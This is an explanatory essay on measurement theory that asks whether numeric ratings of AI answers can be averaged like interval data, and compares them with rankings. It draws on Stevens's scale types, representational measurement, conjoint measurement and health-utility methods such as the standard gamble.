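# What numeric ratings assume about human values that rankings do not

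## What is the difference between rating an answer and ranking it?

Rating and ranking are two ways of recording a judgment of quality. A rating, or absolute score, is a number or category that a judge gives to one item on its own, such as 4 out of 5. A ranking, or comparison, records which of two or more items is better, but not by how much. AI developers use both to evaluate a model's answers and to train the model to give better ones. They need these judgments because many tasks, such as writing a poem or choosing a kind tone, have no correct answer that a program can check.

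People average scores, subtract one from another, or use them as rewards in training. Doing so assumes that the step from 2 to 3 represents the same difference in value as the step from 4 to 5, and that the steps stay the same size across raters, prompts and time. A ranking gives only the order of the answers, so it requires no assumption about the size of the steps. Measurement theory studies such assumptions and when relations among numbers reflect relations among the things they describe.

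### Formats of judgment

The rater may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models from human feedback describes the formats in use. A rater may see one answer and score it from 1 to 5, or see two answers and pick the better one. In a graded comparison, the rater also states how strong the preference is, commonly on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the rater had to prefer one answer. Many products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which is a rating with two categories. Image generators often show several pictures and record which one the user picks. A full ranking puts a set of answers in order, and ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons.

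Every format loses some information. A rater who prefers A to B may think that both are bad, but a plain comparison can't record this. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions this gap when it explains what an absolute scale can add. Ratings lose fine distinctions. On the five-point helpfulness scale of HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers from Nvidia, two answers can both get a 3 even if a reader who saw them side by side would prefer one.

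*HelpSteer2-Preference*, which describes a follow-up dataset, reports that comparisons derived by subtracting one rating from another were relatively poor training data. It suggests that annotators who rate answers individually may have different expectations from annotators who compare them. If that is right, a rating is a different judgment from a comparison, and one cannot treat it as a comparison with extra detail. Graded comparisons raise the question of step size again, since anyone who codes "better" as 1 and "much better" as 2 has to explain why the second preference counts double.

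### From judgments to rewards and published scores

Training a model by trial and error takes far more feedback than people can give. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human or AI judgments and use them to train a reward model, which gives each output a number. They then train the original model to produce outputs that get higher numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to score behaviour so that the clip with the higher total was more likely to be preferred. It used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one clip is preferred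 to the other. A second network, which controlled the robot, learned to maximise its total predicted score, and its new behaviour provided more clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips.

The training signal in this scheme is a number, although no person ever gave one.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robotics tasks and on goals like the backflip that have no obvious formula. They also ran an experiment in which a simulated rater supplied the true total reward of each clip, and they fitted the reward model to those totals instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a great deal, and neither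 method was consistently ahead on Atari. Because the simulated rater was always consistent, the experiment shows how easily a network fits the two kinds of data, but not how reliable people are at providing them.

According to Lambert, almost everyone now trains on pairwise judgments, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings as secondary data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

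Ratings are common in evaluation, where the aim is a score that people outside the project can read. One example is Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the users and operates the simulated tools, a second model responds, and an AI judge scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy and concretely dangerous behaviour. On each dimension, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thousands of such scores must be averaged to produce one figure per model. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to an outside summary titled *Petri*, three models from different companies scored each transcript from 362 scenarios, and the final figures were averages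 over all transcripts and scorers.

Evaluators then judge models by comparing their scores. The system card reports that on Anthropic's own automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on "overall misaligned behavior" and an improvement over Claude Mythos 5. Readers need to know what kind of number the score is to understand what a slight regression means.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

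The standard classification of such numbers comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members ended as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measurement comes in several forms. The forms differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing any of the information they record. A change that loses none is called an admissible transformation of the scale.

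| Scale | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | ax, with a positive | Length, mass |

The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. A geologist could replace these with any ten increasing numbers without losing information. Celsius allows much less freedom. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit, which works equally well, but squaring every temperature would make equal differences unequal. Length allows only a change of unit, such as multiplying inches by 2.54 to get centimetres, because zero length is not set by convention. Stevens also described a nominal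 scale, which uses numbers only as names, as on football shirts.

The type of scale determines which summary statistics make sense. Stevens allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal scales but reserved means and standard deviations for interval scales and above. He wrote that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and, strictly speaking, should not be averaged. He did not want to ban the practice, though, since it often led to fruitful results. He warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

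Stevens proposed that if a scale still does its job after someone squares or cubes all its values, it is not an interval scale. Squaring turns ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. If the instructions to people rating AI answers only describe five levels of quality in words, it is hard to say how the squared labels would make the scale less useful, so it is probably not an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* similarly says of surveys that measure agreement from 1 to 7 that, without further evidence, there is no reason to think the step from 5 to 6 is the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

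Changing a scale's range may change how raters use it. Anthropic's announcement of Petri in October 2025 illustrated the judge's scores on scales from 0 to 1, while the tool's documentation now uses 1 to 10. The formula 9x + 1 converts the first range to the second, and this is an admissible transformation for an interval scale, but real raters may not adjust their scores so exactly. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected ratings from people and language models on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that the two groups agreed best on 0–5. If every rater had simply stretched the same judgments to fit the longer scales, agreement would have stayed the same apart from rounding.

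### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, used admissible transformations to test whether a numerical statement is meaningful. A statement is meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it.

They illustrated this with the weather. Suppose yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. The ratio of today's maximum to yesterday's is 1.10 in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Since the choice of scale is arbitrary, "the ratio is 1.10" has no clear empirical meaning until someone names the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either scale, because subtraction removes the constant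 added in the conversion and division cancels the multiplier.

A statement can be meaningful in this sense and still be false. For example, a false statement about ratios of temperature differences is meaningful because it is false on every thermometer. The test applies to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. On an interval scale, it is not meaningful to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third, because moving the zero can reverse the answer. But it is meaningful to say that the mean maximum is higher in January than in February, even though computing a mean involves adding. If every temperature x becomes ax + b, with a positive, each month's mean m becomes am + b, so the larger mean stays larger.

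That last result justifies comparing average scores if the scores are on an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, every increasing function is an admissible transformation, so the proof fails.

### A worked example

Suppose two models answer the same three prompts and a rater scores each answer from 1 to 5. Model A gets 3, 3 and 3. Model B gets 1, 4 and 5. Relabeling the five categories as 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 keeps them in the same order, so on an ordinal scale the new labels are as good as the old ones.

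| | Original labels | Mean | New labels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 1, 4, 5 | 3.33 | 1, 4.5, 5 | 3.5 |

Changing the labels moves the higher mean from model B to model A, even though the rater's judgments are identical in both columns. So if the ratings are only ordinal, "B has the higher mean" is not a meaningful statement.

Let g₁ be the gap in value between categories 1 and 2, g₂ the gap between 2 and 3, and so on up to g₄. Model B has the higher mean exactly when 2g₃ + g₄ is greater than g₁ + g₂. The left side is how much better B's two good answers are than a middling one, and the right side is how much worse its bad answer is. With equal gaps, the left side is larger, by 3 to 2. But if a 1 stands for an answer that could injure someone and a 3 for a dull but harmless one, g₁ + g₂ may be far larger, which would make A the better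 model on average. Taking the mean of labels numbered 1 to 5 assumes the gaps are equal, and so settles this trade-off even if no one has considered it.

The frequently cited version of this example comes from the mathematician Fred Roberts. Fisher (2004) retells it in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*. One group scores 4, 4, 4 and another scores 5, 4, 1. Relabelling the five categories as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200 moves the second group's mean from below the first group's to just above it, at 101 against 100. Roberts pointed out that no such relabelling would change the result of comparing medians. For models A and B, the median favours B under both sets of labels, but it ignores how bad B's worst answer was.

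Some comparisons of means hold under any increasing relabelling of the scores. If one model scores 3, 4 and 5 and another scores 2, 4 and 4, the first is level or ahead at every place from worst to best, so its mean stays higher however the scores are relabelled in this way. A reversal is possible only when each model is ahead at some places, as happens when one model is steady and the other erratic. Fisher notes that reversals are less likely between groups with a similar spread of scores.

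Where the scores do cross, collecting more data does not prevent a reversal. A thousand further answers in the same proportions would make B's lead statistically secure, but the new labels would still reverse it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* criticises leaderboards for routinely treating ordinal scores as interval data, an error that can reverse estimated effects and that collecting more scores does not correct.

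All of this depends on whether the ratings are only ordinal, and sources disagree about that. Machine Learning from Human Preferences, a Stanford textbook, says in its conclusion that ratings carry cardinal information, meaning information about the size of differences, but are hard to calibrate. The encyclopedia's remark about agreement scales suggests instead that ratings are only ordinal. The numerals 1 to 5 look the same in either case. What would have to be true of a rater's values for one point to mark the same difference everywhere on the scale?

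## What must be true of values for equal steps to mean equal differences?

Anyone can check that equal steps in length are equal by laying rods end to end. Two one-centimetre rods match a two-centimetre rod, and this holds anywhere along the ruler. Quality cannot be checked this way, because two mediocre answers put together do not make a good one. The physicist Norman Campbell thought measurement required an operation like laying rods end to end, and concluded that psychologists had nothing that deserved the name and probably never would.

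The representational theory of measurement, which behavioural scientists and mathematicians developed from about 1950, contradicts that conclusion. It starts from judgments that people can make without numbers and specifies the pattern those judgments must follow for numbers to represent them. Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* surveys several such patterns, including one that requires only judgments about which of two differences is larger.

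### Ordering differences

Suppose a person can look at four answers and say whether choosing A over B is at least as big a gain as choosing C over D. Write AB for the gain from B to A. The aim is to give every answer a number v so that

AB is at least as big as CD exactly when v(A) − v(B) ≥ v(C) − v(D).

The person never states a number or the size of a gain. Such numbers exist if the judgments meet five conditions:

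- The person can put all the gains in order. Of any two, one is at least as big as the other, and if AB is at least as big as CD and CD at least as big as EF, then AB is at least as big as EF.
- Reversing two gains reverses their order. If AB is at least as big as CD, then DC is at least as big as BA, because the move that gains more in one direction loses more in the other.
- Gains add consistently. If AB is at least as big as A′B′, and BC is at least as big as B′C′, then AC is at least as big as A′C′.
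- There are enough answers to match any gap (solvability). If AB is bigger than CD, some answer lies between A and B at exactly the distance CD from one of them.
- No gap is infinitely larger than another (the Archimedean condition). Enough equal steps of any size, however small, will cover any gap.

The first three conditions follow from the formula by simple arithmetic, so the formula cannot describe the values of a person who breaks one of them. Wolff (2023) explains in *The Philosophical Significance of the Representational Theory of Measurement* that conditions like solvability are there to make the proof work and do not follow from the numbers. A person with perfectly regular values would fail solvability if the only available answers had values of 0, 1 and 3, because there would be no answer at 2 to split the gap from 1 to 3 into steps equal to the gap from 0 to 1.

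The Archimedean condition excludes some values that people might hold. An evaluator might believe, for example, that no amount of better style could make up for one dangerous instruction. No number of steps in style would then add up to the gap in safety, so ordinary numbers could not represent both.

If all five conditions hold, the numbers are fixed except for the zero and the unit. If the worse of two answers is labeled 0 and the better one 1, then an answer as far above the better one as the better one is above the worse must get 2, and an answer halfway between them must get ½. Continuing in this way leaves only one possible number for every other answer. Starting with the labels 3 and 5 instead would turn each answer's number v into 2v + 3, which is an admissible transformation of an interval scale. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling, 2006) later gave simpler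 and more general conditions for the same kind of result.

### How a rater can break additivity

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle and gets six correct answers. Three recommend vinegar and differ only in their typos. The other three recommend citric acid and differ only in length.

| | Vinegar | Citric acid |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A: no mistakes | A′: 60 words |
| Middle | B: one mistake | B′: 90 words |
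| Worst | C: two mistakes | C′: 120 words |

The rater barely notices 30 extra words but always notices a typing mistake, so AB seems bigger than A′B′, and BC seems bigger than B′C′. But when the rater compares the best answers with the worst, C′ is twice as long as A′ and seems rambling, while two small mistakes still seem minor, so A′C′ seems bigger than AC.

Each judgment is reasonable, but no numbers fit all three. The first two judgments give v(A) − v(B) > v(A′) − v(B′) and v(B) − v(C) > v(B′) − v(C′). Adding these inequalities cancels v(B) and v(B′) and leaves v(A) − v(C) > v(A′) − v(C′), which contradicts the third judgment. The same rater could easily score the six answers from 1 to 5, and the scores would not show the conflict.

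Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, proposes a similar test for sensations, using equal gaps, and directs it at Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in 1860. Fechner made a series of stimuli, each just noticeably stronger than the last, and counted every step as one unit. Michell objects that even if the steps are equal, two steps together are twice as big as one only if differences add, which Fechner never checked. The same objection applies to rating scales. A rater may sincerely say that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3, but that alone doesn't make the difference between 1 and 3 twice as large as either step.

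A single inconsistent answer in a test of these conditions could be a slip, so a tester has to repeat the questions and look for a stable pattern. Wolff notes that the theory does little to address error, and that its axioms usually assume infinitely many objects, which no experiment can supply. If a rater passes, that is some evidence that differences add over the answers tested, but it doesn't prove that they add over all answers.

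Economists also worry about where the judgments come from. A choice between A and B reveals which one a person prefers, but a judgment that one gain is bigger than another seems to rest on introspection. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) link economists' long reluctance to use cardinal utility to the field's view that choices are the main kind of data, and they examine Suppes's attempt to derive cardinal utility from choices. One way to compare gains through a choice is to give a person B and D and offer to exchange either B for A or D for C. The choice shows which gain is bigger only if the value of one item doesn't depend on which other item the person holds.

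### Trade-offs between two attributes

In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method called conjoint measurement, which requires only a ranking of items that vary in two attributes, not judgments about differences. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently reached a similar result in 1960. Luce and Suppes think this development may have done more than any other to persuade psychologists that they could measure things without laying them end to end.

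Suppose answers differ in how many factual errors they contain and how long the user waits for them. A user finds an answer with two errors after 10 seconds exactly as good as an answer with one error after 20 seconds. For this user, waiting 20 seconds instead of 10 loses as much value as removing one of the two errors adds. If the user also finds two errors after 20 seconds exactly as good as one error after 35 seconds, then waiting 35 seconds instead of 20 loses the same amount of value. The waits of 10, 20 and 35 seconds are therefore equally spaced in value, with the removed error as the unit, although they are not equally spaced in time.

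For this to work everywhere, there must be a number f for each level of accuracy and a number g for each wait time, such that the user prefers whichever answer has the higher f + g. One necessary condition is independence, which means that if fewer errors are better at one wait time, they must be better at every wait time. Other pairs of attributes may fail this condition. For example, more detail improves a correct answer, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing and therefore worse.

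Independence is not enough, and the further condition is double cancellation. Let a, b and c be three levels of accuracy, and x, y and z three waits:

If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x).

If value is a sum, the first two statements mean f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). Adding them cancels f(b) and g(y), leaving f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

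Suppose a user compares answers that contain no errors, one error or two errors and take 10, 30 or 60 seconds to arrive. The user thinks that no errors after 30 seconds is at least as good as one error after 10, and that one error after 60 seconds is at least as good as two errors after 30. If the ranking comes from adding an accuracy score to a waiting score, the user must also think that no errors after 60 seconds is at least as good as two errors after 10. An impatient user might agree with the first two judgments but prefer two errors after 10 seconds to no errors after 60. That user can rank all nine combinations without contradiction, and can prefer fewer errors at every wait and shorter waits at every level of accuracy, but no sum of an accuracy score and a waiting score reproduces the ranking.

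When double cancellation, independence and the solvability and Archimedean conditions hold, the ranking determines f and g except for the choice of a zero for each and a unit shared by both. Luce and Suppes add that with three or more attributes, a suitably stronger form of independence makes a separate cancellation test unnecessary.

A product can fit the ranking as well as a sum can. If f + g ranks the answers correctly, so does the product of e^f and e^g, because raising e to a power preserves order. Equal steps in the sum become equal ratios in the product. The ranking therefore shows that the waits are equally spaced if value is a sum, but treating value as a sum is a choice. Wolff likewise points out that, in physical measurement, we could represent laying rods end to end by multiplication instead of addition, and that the axioms give no reason not to. Judged differences leave the same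 choice open, since any order of differences in v is also an order of ratios in e^v.

### What averages assume and what rankings assume

Even if a rater's values meet these conditions, the rater's scores may not measure them. Michell distinguishes the task of finding out whether an attribute is quantitative from the task of building a procedure that estimates its amounts. A rater could pass every test above and still use five categories of very different widths. Someone who averages ratings and treats the result as an amount of value therefore assumes all of the following:

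- The rater's differences in value can be compared, and they add consistently.
- Each point on the scale covers the same amount of value.
- That amount is the same for every prompt, so that a point for a poem counts as much as a point for medical advice.
- It is the same for every rater, and for every criterion if the average combines scores for, say, tone and accuracy.
- It stays the same over time.
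- An item's score depends on the item and not on what else the rater has seen.

If one rater scores everything a point lower than a colleague, that point cancels out of the difference between two models when both raters score the same models on the same prompts. But if one rater spreads the same judgments over twice as many points, that rater's opinions have twice the influence on the difference.

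Research on perception gives reason to doubt the last assumption. Luce and Suppes describe experiments in which people had to identify which of several signals they had just received. The standard model assumes that the same signal produces a slightly different sensation each time, and researchers can estimate how much the sensation varies. The estimate roughly tripled as the number of possible signals increased from two to about seven, then stopped rising. Luce and Suppes conclude that the sensation seems to depend on which other signals were possible, as well as on the signal itself.

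Rankings avoid most of these assumptions but make some of their own. One is completeness, the assumption that for any two answers the rater can call one better or call them equal. A rater who compares a funny poem with a moving one may have no opinion, which is different from thinking them equally good. The people in Christiano and colleagues' experiment could decline to compare two clips for this reason, but many rating tools require an answer.

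Another condition is transitivity, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This can fail with the citric acid answers, because the rater may see no difference in quality between 60 and 90 words, or between 90 and 120, but clearly prefer 60 to 120. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physical comparisons have the same problem, because an instrument detects only approximate equality. Cycles can also arise when the rater focuses on different qualities in different pairs, so that A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on tone and C beats A on brevity. A ranking also assumes that adding another answer to the set doesn't change which of two answers the rater prefers.

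Ratings also assume that preferences are complete and transitive, but they hide any failure of these assumptions. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order is always transitive, so a rater who gives three answers a 2, a 3 and a 4 cannot express a cyclic preference among them. Comparing the answers in separate pairs would reveal the cycle.

Numbers assigned from a ranking can suggest equal differences that the ranking does not establish. Rizza's *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (2025) describes a simple way to number ranked items. The first item gets any positive number r. The second gets r + ½ if the person prefers it to the first, or r/2 if not. A third item that falls between them gets the average of their numbers. These numbers preserve the order, but so would any others that increase with preference. The middle item appears to be exactly halfway between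 the other two only because the procedure averages their numbers.

### Does it matter where the numbers come from?

People usually average ratings without running any of these tests, and psychologists and statisticians have long argued about whether they should. Michell argues that an attribute can have an order without being quantitative, and that only evidence can show whether it is quantitative. He defines measurement as finding the ratio between an amount of an attribute and a unit of that attribute, so by his definition an attribute that has no amounts can't be measured.

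Michell blames Stevens for letting psychologists avoid the question. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule, and a researcher can always make up a rule. In one university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used a definition of Stevens's form, and none came close to the definition used in physics.

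In the relabelling example, new labels moved the higher mean from model B to model A. Under Michell's distinction, the problem depends on whether the rater's values are quantitative or only ordered. If they are quantitative, one model has a higher average value, but we can't tell which from the labels. If they are only ordered, neither model has a higher average, so training the rater couldn't reveal one.

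Lord (1953) replied with a parable in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor, who used to teach that test scores must never be averaged, sells numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The first-year team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. A statistician finds that the machine's original numbers had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the team's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The team's mean is therefore 10 standard errors too low, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The professor protests that shirt numbers aren't even ordinal, and the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws more than a billion samples of 1,600 from the machine, and only two have means that far from 54.3.

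Some critics of Stevens went further and argued that what the numbers measure is irrelevant to a statistical test, because the test only assesses whether they are likely to be a random sample from a larger set. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, disagree. They argue that although the shirt numbers only name the players, the statistician's conclusion is about the machine's bias, which the numbers measure on an interval scale. If so, the statistician follows Stevens's rule, and the parable doesn't refute it.

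Lord's argument does justify one use of averages in the relabelling example. With enough data, a test could show that model B would get the higher mean label on new prompts of the same kind. This prediction is about labels, so it can be correct even if the categories are unevenly spaced. But a developer choosing between the models wants to know which model's answers are worth more, and the arithmetic can't determine which labels to use.

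Zand Scholten and Borsboom also report two practical objections to Stevens. Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich argued in 1966 that the statistics he would forbid usually agree with the ones he would allow. That may be true overall, but it helps little when one model is steady and the other erratic, as in the relabelling example. Velleman and Wilkinson argued in 1993 that real data often don't fit his types. Ratings of AI answers may well be an example, since raters could convey something about the size of differences without keeping every step equal.

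Operationalists deny that a useful score needs deeper justification. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, the quality of an answer is just the score the rating procedure produces. Bridgman accepted that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light pulses are strictly two different concepts. Likewise, the old and new labels define two kinds of quality, and model B leads on one while model A leads on the other. This removes the contradiction, but the developer still doesn't know which model to choose.

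*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) lists further problems with operationalism, including that it makes every procedure reliable by definition. If a rater became stricter over the summer, an operationalist of this kind would have to say that the concept of quality had changed, and could not call the new scores mistaken. Stevens held a milder view and judged scales by how well they described the data. A developer could follow him by choosing whichever labels best predict whether users return. That is sensible for predicting user behaviour, but the spacing of the labels then reflects return rates, and users may come back for answers that are bad for them.

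The history of temperature suggests a compromise, in which people choose a scale but base the choice on evidence. The physicist Ernst Mach argued that there is no fact about which liquid or gas expands most evenly with heat until people choose one as the standard. Tal replies that such choices were not arbitrary. Mid-nineteenth-century scientists based their temperature scale on the expansion of air after detailed experiments to find which thermometers gave reproducible results. Better instruments and better concepts then helped improve each other.

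Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being can develop in the same way, because ethical judgments affect what they ought to measure. Ratings of AI answers have the same problem. Experiments can show which scale gives the most reproducible scores, but they can't show how much worse a dangerous answer is than a dull one.

A particular decision may need much less than a full interval scale. In the relabelling example, model B leads if its 4 and its 5 together gain more over a 3 than its 1 loses. If the rater judges the drop from 3 to 1 to be no bigger than the rise from 3 to 5, model B wins under every set of labels consistent with that judgment, because the rise from 3 to 4 is an additional gain. If the rater judges the drop to be bigger, either model could win, and the rater would have to say how much bigger it is.

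## Can gambles, trade-offs or prices give values a unit?

Economists and health researchers have spent decades developing ways to ask how much bigger one difference in value is than another. A health service that can fund either hip operations or a cancer drug needs to know how much each would improve people's lives, and ranking illnesses by severity is not enough. Researchers therefore ask people what risk they would take, how many years of life they would give up or how much money they would pay. The answers are probabilities, years or dollars, which already have units.

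### Expected utility and the standard gamble

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles can produce an interval scale. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms for such preferences. Completeness and transitivity, which every ranking assumes, must hold for gambles too. The remaining axioms are:

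- Independence: if X is better than Y, adding the same chance of Z to both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

Like the Archimedean condition for judged differences, continuity rules out one difference in value being infinitely larger than another. An evaluator violates it by refusing any chance of a dangerous answer, however small, in return for better style.

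Suppose a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the person treats a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as equivalent to a simple gamble with the same overall probabilities. Then, by the theorem, every outcome x has a number u(x), called its utility, such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The only other utilities with this property have the form au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive, so utility is measured on an interval scale.

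The standard gamble is a procedure for finding these numbers. Let A be the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and C the worst, with a utility of 0. An interviewer offers a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The person probably takes the gamble when p is 99% and refuses it when p is 10%, so the interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If this happens at 80%, then

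u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The gap between C and B is therefore four times the gap between B and A.

Utilities can be averaged because probabilities can. Suppose another outcome, D, has a utility of 0.5. A coin toss between B and D is then as good as a coin toss between an 80% chance and a 50% chance of A, with C otherwise. That gives a 65% chance of A overall, so the coin toss has a utility of 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5.

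People often violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In a version with dollars, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second means the opposite. A standard gamble would still assign numbers to such a person's outcomes, but the numbers would not predict the person's other choices.

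### Years, lines and prices

Health researchers usually give full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0. In the standard gamble, a patient with chronic back pain, for example, chooses between living with the pain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. Kim, Lee and Jo (2017) call this method the gold standard for valuing health states.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a severe skin disease, used a typical version. An interviewer asked each participant to choose between 10 years in a described state of health, followed by death, and a shorter time t in full health. The interviewer varied t until the participant had no preference, and the state's value was t/10. If 10 years with back pain are as good as 7 healthy years,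 back pain has a value of 0.7.

*Study protocol for valuing EQ-5D-3L and EORTC-8D health states*, a plan for a survey in Sri Lanka, notes that most valuations of the EQ-5D, a standard description of health, have used the time trade-off since 1995. It cites an earlier conclusion that the general public finds this method easier than the standard gamble. But the answers can be coarse. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, Hungarian patients chose how many years to give up from a list that started at six months, so a patient willing to give up only two months had to choose between values of 1 and 0.95.

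The visual analogue scale is a line on which people mark how good a health state is. In *Health state utilities for non small cell lung cancer*, interviewers asked 100 people in London to place each state between 0 for immediate death and 100 for perfect health. Participants could change their marks until they reflected their preferences. If a participant had marked back pain at 60, its value would have been 0.6.

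The ends of the line differ between studies. The Hungarian patients' line ran from the worst health they could imagine to the best. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, participants put their favourite of four states at the top and their least favourite at the bottom. Suppose a Hungarian patient would put death at 20 and back pain at 60. On a scale where death is 0 and the best imaginable health is 1, back pain would be at (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.5. Researchers cannot compare the patient's 60 with a 60 from London unless they ask where death belongs on the line.

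To measure willingness to pay, a researcher describes a benefit and asks for the highest price a person would pay, or names a price and raises it until the person refuses. If a patient would pay $300 a month to end back pain and $100 to end heartburn, the first benefit is worth three times as much in money. Money has a true zero, so this ratio does not depend on the currency. But it is a ratio of values only if each dollar matters equally to the patient, and the third hundred dollars may be much harder to give up than the first. A rich patient may also offer more than a poor one for the same relief.

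| Method | Patient's answer | Result for back pain | What the result assumes if it is an amount of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Back pain for certain is as good as an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death | 0.8 | Expected utility measures value |
| Time trade-off | 10 years with back pain are as good as 7 healthy years | 0.7 | Each year counts equally |
| Visual analogue scale | 60 on a line from 0 to 100 | 0.6 | Equal distances on the line are equal differences in value |
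| Willingness to pay | At most $300 a month for relief | $300 a month | Each dollar counts equally, and the patient would really pay |

### Do the methods agree?

If these methods measured the same quantity, their results would differ only in unit, zero and random error. The patients in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of two operations for cancer of the gullet, valued their own health and seven possible states by both visual analogue scale and standard gamble. Both methods put the disease-free state highest of the seven and an inoperable tumour lowest, but the visual analogue scores were lower for every state, with differences that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times.

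The gap does not appear in every study. *Similar responses to EQ-5D-3L by two elicitation methods* (Wang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the visual analogue scale and the time trade-off gave similar responses.

A gap between visual analogue and standard gamble values would do little harm if a stable curve converted one into the other, but the curve would not show which scale, if either, had equal steps in value. Suppose the curve is 1 − (1 − v)^1.6, where v is a visual analogue value between 0 and 1. A state at 0.6 would then have a standard gamble value of about 0.77. The visual analogue step from 0.5 to 0.6 would become a step of about 0.10 in the gamble, while the step from 0.8 to 0.9 would become a step of only about 0.05, so at most one of the two scales could have equal steps in value.

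To fit such curves, researchers need people to value the same states by several methods. In *The comparability and reliability of five health-state valuation methods*, Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) asked 104 students to value 13 health states by standard gamble, time trade-off, rating scale, willingness to pay and paired comparisons. A curve that fits a group's average values may still be wrong for individuals, because people differ in how they respond to risk, time and loss.

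Suppose life with back pain is really worth 0.6 of a life in full health to one patient. People often give high probabilities less weight than they should, an effect psychologists call probability weighting. If the patient gives an 80% chance of full health a weight of only 0.6, they will be indifferent between the gamble and life with back pain at 80%, and the standard gamble will give a value of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

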